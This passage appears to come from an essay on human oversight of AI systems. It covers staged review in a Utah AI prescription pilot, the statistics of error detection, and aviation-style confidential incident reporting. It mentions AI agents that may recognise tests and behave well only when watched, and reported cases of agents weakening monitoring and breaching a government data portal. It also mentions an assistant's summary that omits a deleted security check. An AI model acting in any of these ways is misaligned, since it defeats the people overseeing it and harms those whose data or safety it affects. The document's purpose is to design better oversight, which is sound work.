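In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm it could do.

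The earlier limit of 3 ÷ n, for n cases without a disaster, gives some idea of what each stage can show. If the physician finds no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. But this assumes that the physician catches every error. If she catches only a fraction d, the limit becomes

3 ÷ (n × d)

If a reviewer catches 30% of errors (d = 30%), 100 clean cases would only show that the error rate is probably below 10%, and 500 would show that it is probably below 2%. A physician who approves one sensible prescription after another may also become less careful, so her early approvals are weak evidence unless somebody has measured d with seeded tests.

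Staged review also depends on the AI staying the same from the first stage to the last. A new doctor's ability doesn't change overnight, but an AI product can change completely when its developer updates the model. The weekly sample might take a while to reveal the change. Suppose that a service issues 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them and catches every error in that sample, and an update raises the error rate from almost zero to 2%. She has about a one in three chance of seeing an error each week. On average, she would find the first one in the third week, after the AI had made about 12 errors.

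A company that uses this method for AI agents should therefore return to full review after a major update, or at least run the new version on old cases first. It should also loosen review separately for each kind of work, because a good record on button colours is weak evidence of how an agent will handle payments. It should keep requiring advance approval for irreversible actions, however good the record is.

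The most advanced models are also harder to test because they may recognise that they are being tested. There is no reason to suspect that an acne program behaves well only while a physician is watching, but an agent with a hidden aim might. The company can make this more difficult by choosing which work to check only after the agent has finished it, so the agent can't adjust its behaviour to that choice. The agent might still infer from its permissions that review has become looser.

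### Reporting mistakes without punishment

None of these methods will catch every mistake, so organisations also need to hear about the ones they miss. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

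The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others in aviation send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes what others can learn from. NASA can't punish pilots, and the FAA, which can, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

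People choose whether to report, so the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. A rise could mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them. But one good report can describe a hazard that nobody had noticed before.

AI companies have started to disclose incidents too. Fortune reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. That month, OpenAI also described agents that had weakened its monitoring. These disclosures are valuable because outsiders could hardly have discovered most of the cases. But the company decides what to publish and when. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. Information Age reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government heard about it only in September.

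Company disclosures also mostly describe what the AI did, while ASRS collects accounts of what people saw, believed and nearly did. A reviewer might approve a change because an AI assistant's summary left out a deleted security check, then notice an hour later and reverse it. Because no harm resulted, the case may never appear in a company's list of incidents, but other reviewers could learn from it what that assistant's summaries can omit.

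Sharing such reports could be even more useful than in aviation, because thousands of companies may use the same assistant and miss the same errors. The reports should go to a body that neither employs the reviewers nor sells the model. Reporting should also protect reviewers from punishment for honest mistakes, since those who expect to take all the blame will keep quiet. Sánchez recommends that hospitals study how often clinicians override AI, as a possible safety indicator. Override records could also help the body see whether one person's report is part of a pattern.

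Publishing incident reports in full would carry a risthat aviation doesn't have. A detailed account of how an agent evaded a monitor could help attackers, and developers might later train new models on it. The reporting body could publish a general warning and give the details only to people who need them to fix the problem. It would also need logs from the companies, because reviewers can't report mistakes they don't notice.

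### What each practice would need

| Practice | What it presumes | Does AI oversight meet this? | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual-flying practice | The person once learned to do the whole task | Only for short tasks | Reviewers practise small unaided checks and rehearse stopping an agent and restoring the earlier version |
| Separate scores with and without AI | Enough cases with known answers | Rarely for one reviewer | Companies build up a set of solved cases and combine results across the team |
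| Failure training | Failures in training resemble later ones | Partly, since each new model may fail differently | Training covers both missed problems and wrong advice, and changes with the model |
| Threat image projection | Planted threats are realistic and harmless | Partly, since nobody knows all the real errors and a planted flaw can do damage | Companies use errors that escaped earlier reviews and automatically block planted changes from release |
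| Staged loosening of review | The AI will behave the same once review is looser | Not reliably | Review tightens after updates, and reviewers choose samples after the work is finished |
| Confidential reporting | People notice their mistakes and trust whoever receives the report | Partly, since some harmful changes stay hidden for years | An independent body protects reporters, combines their accounts with logs and warns every company that uses the model |
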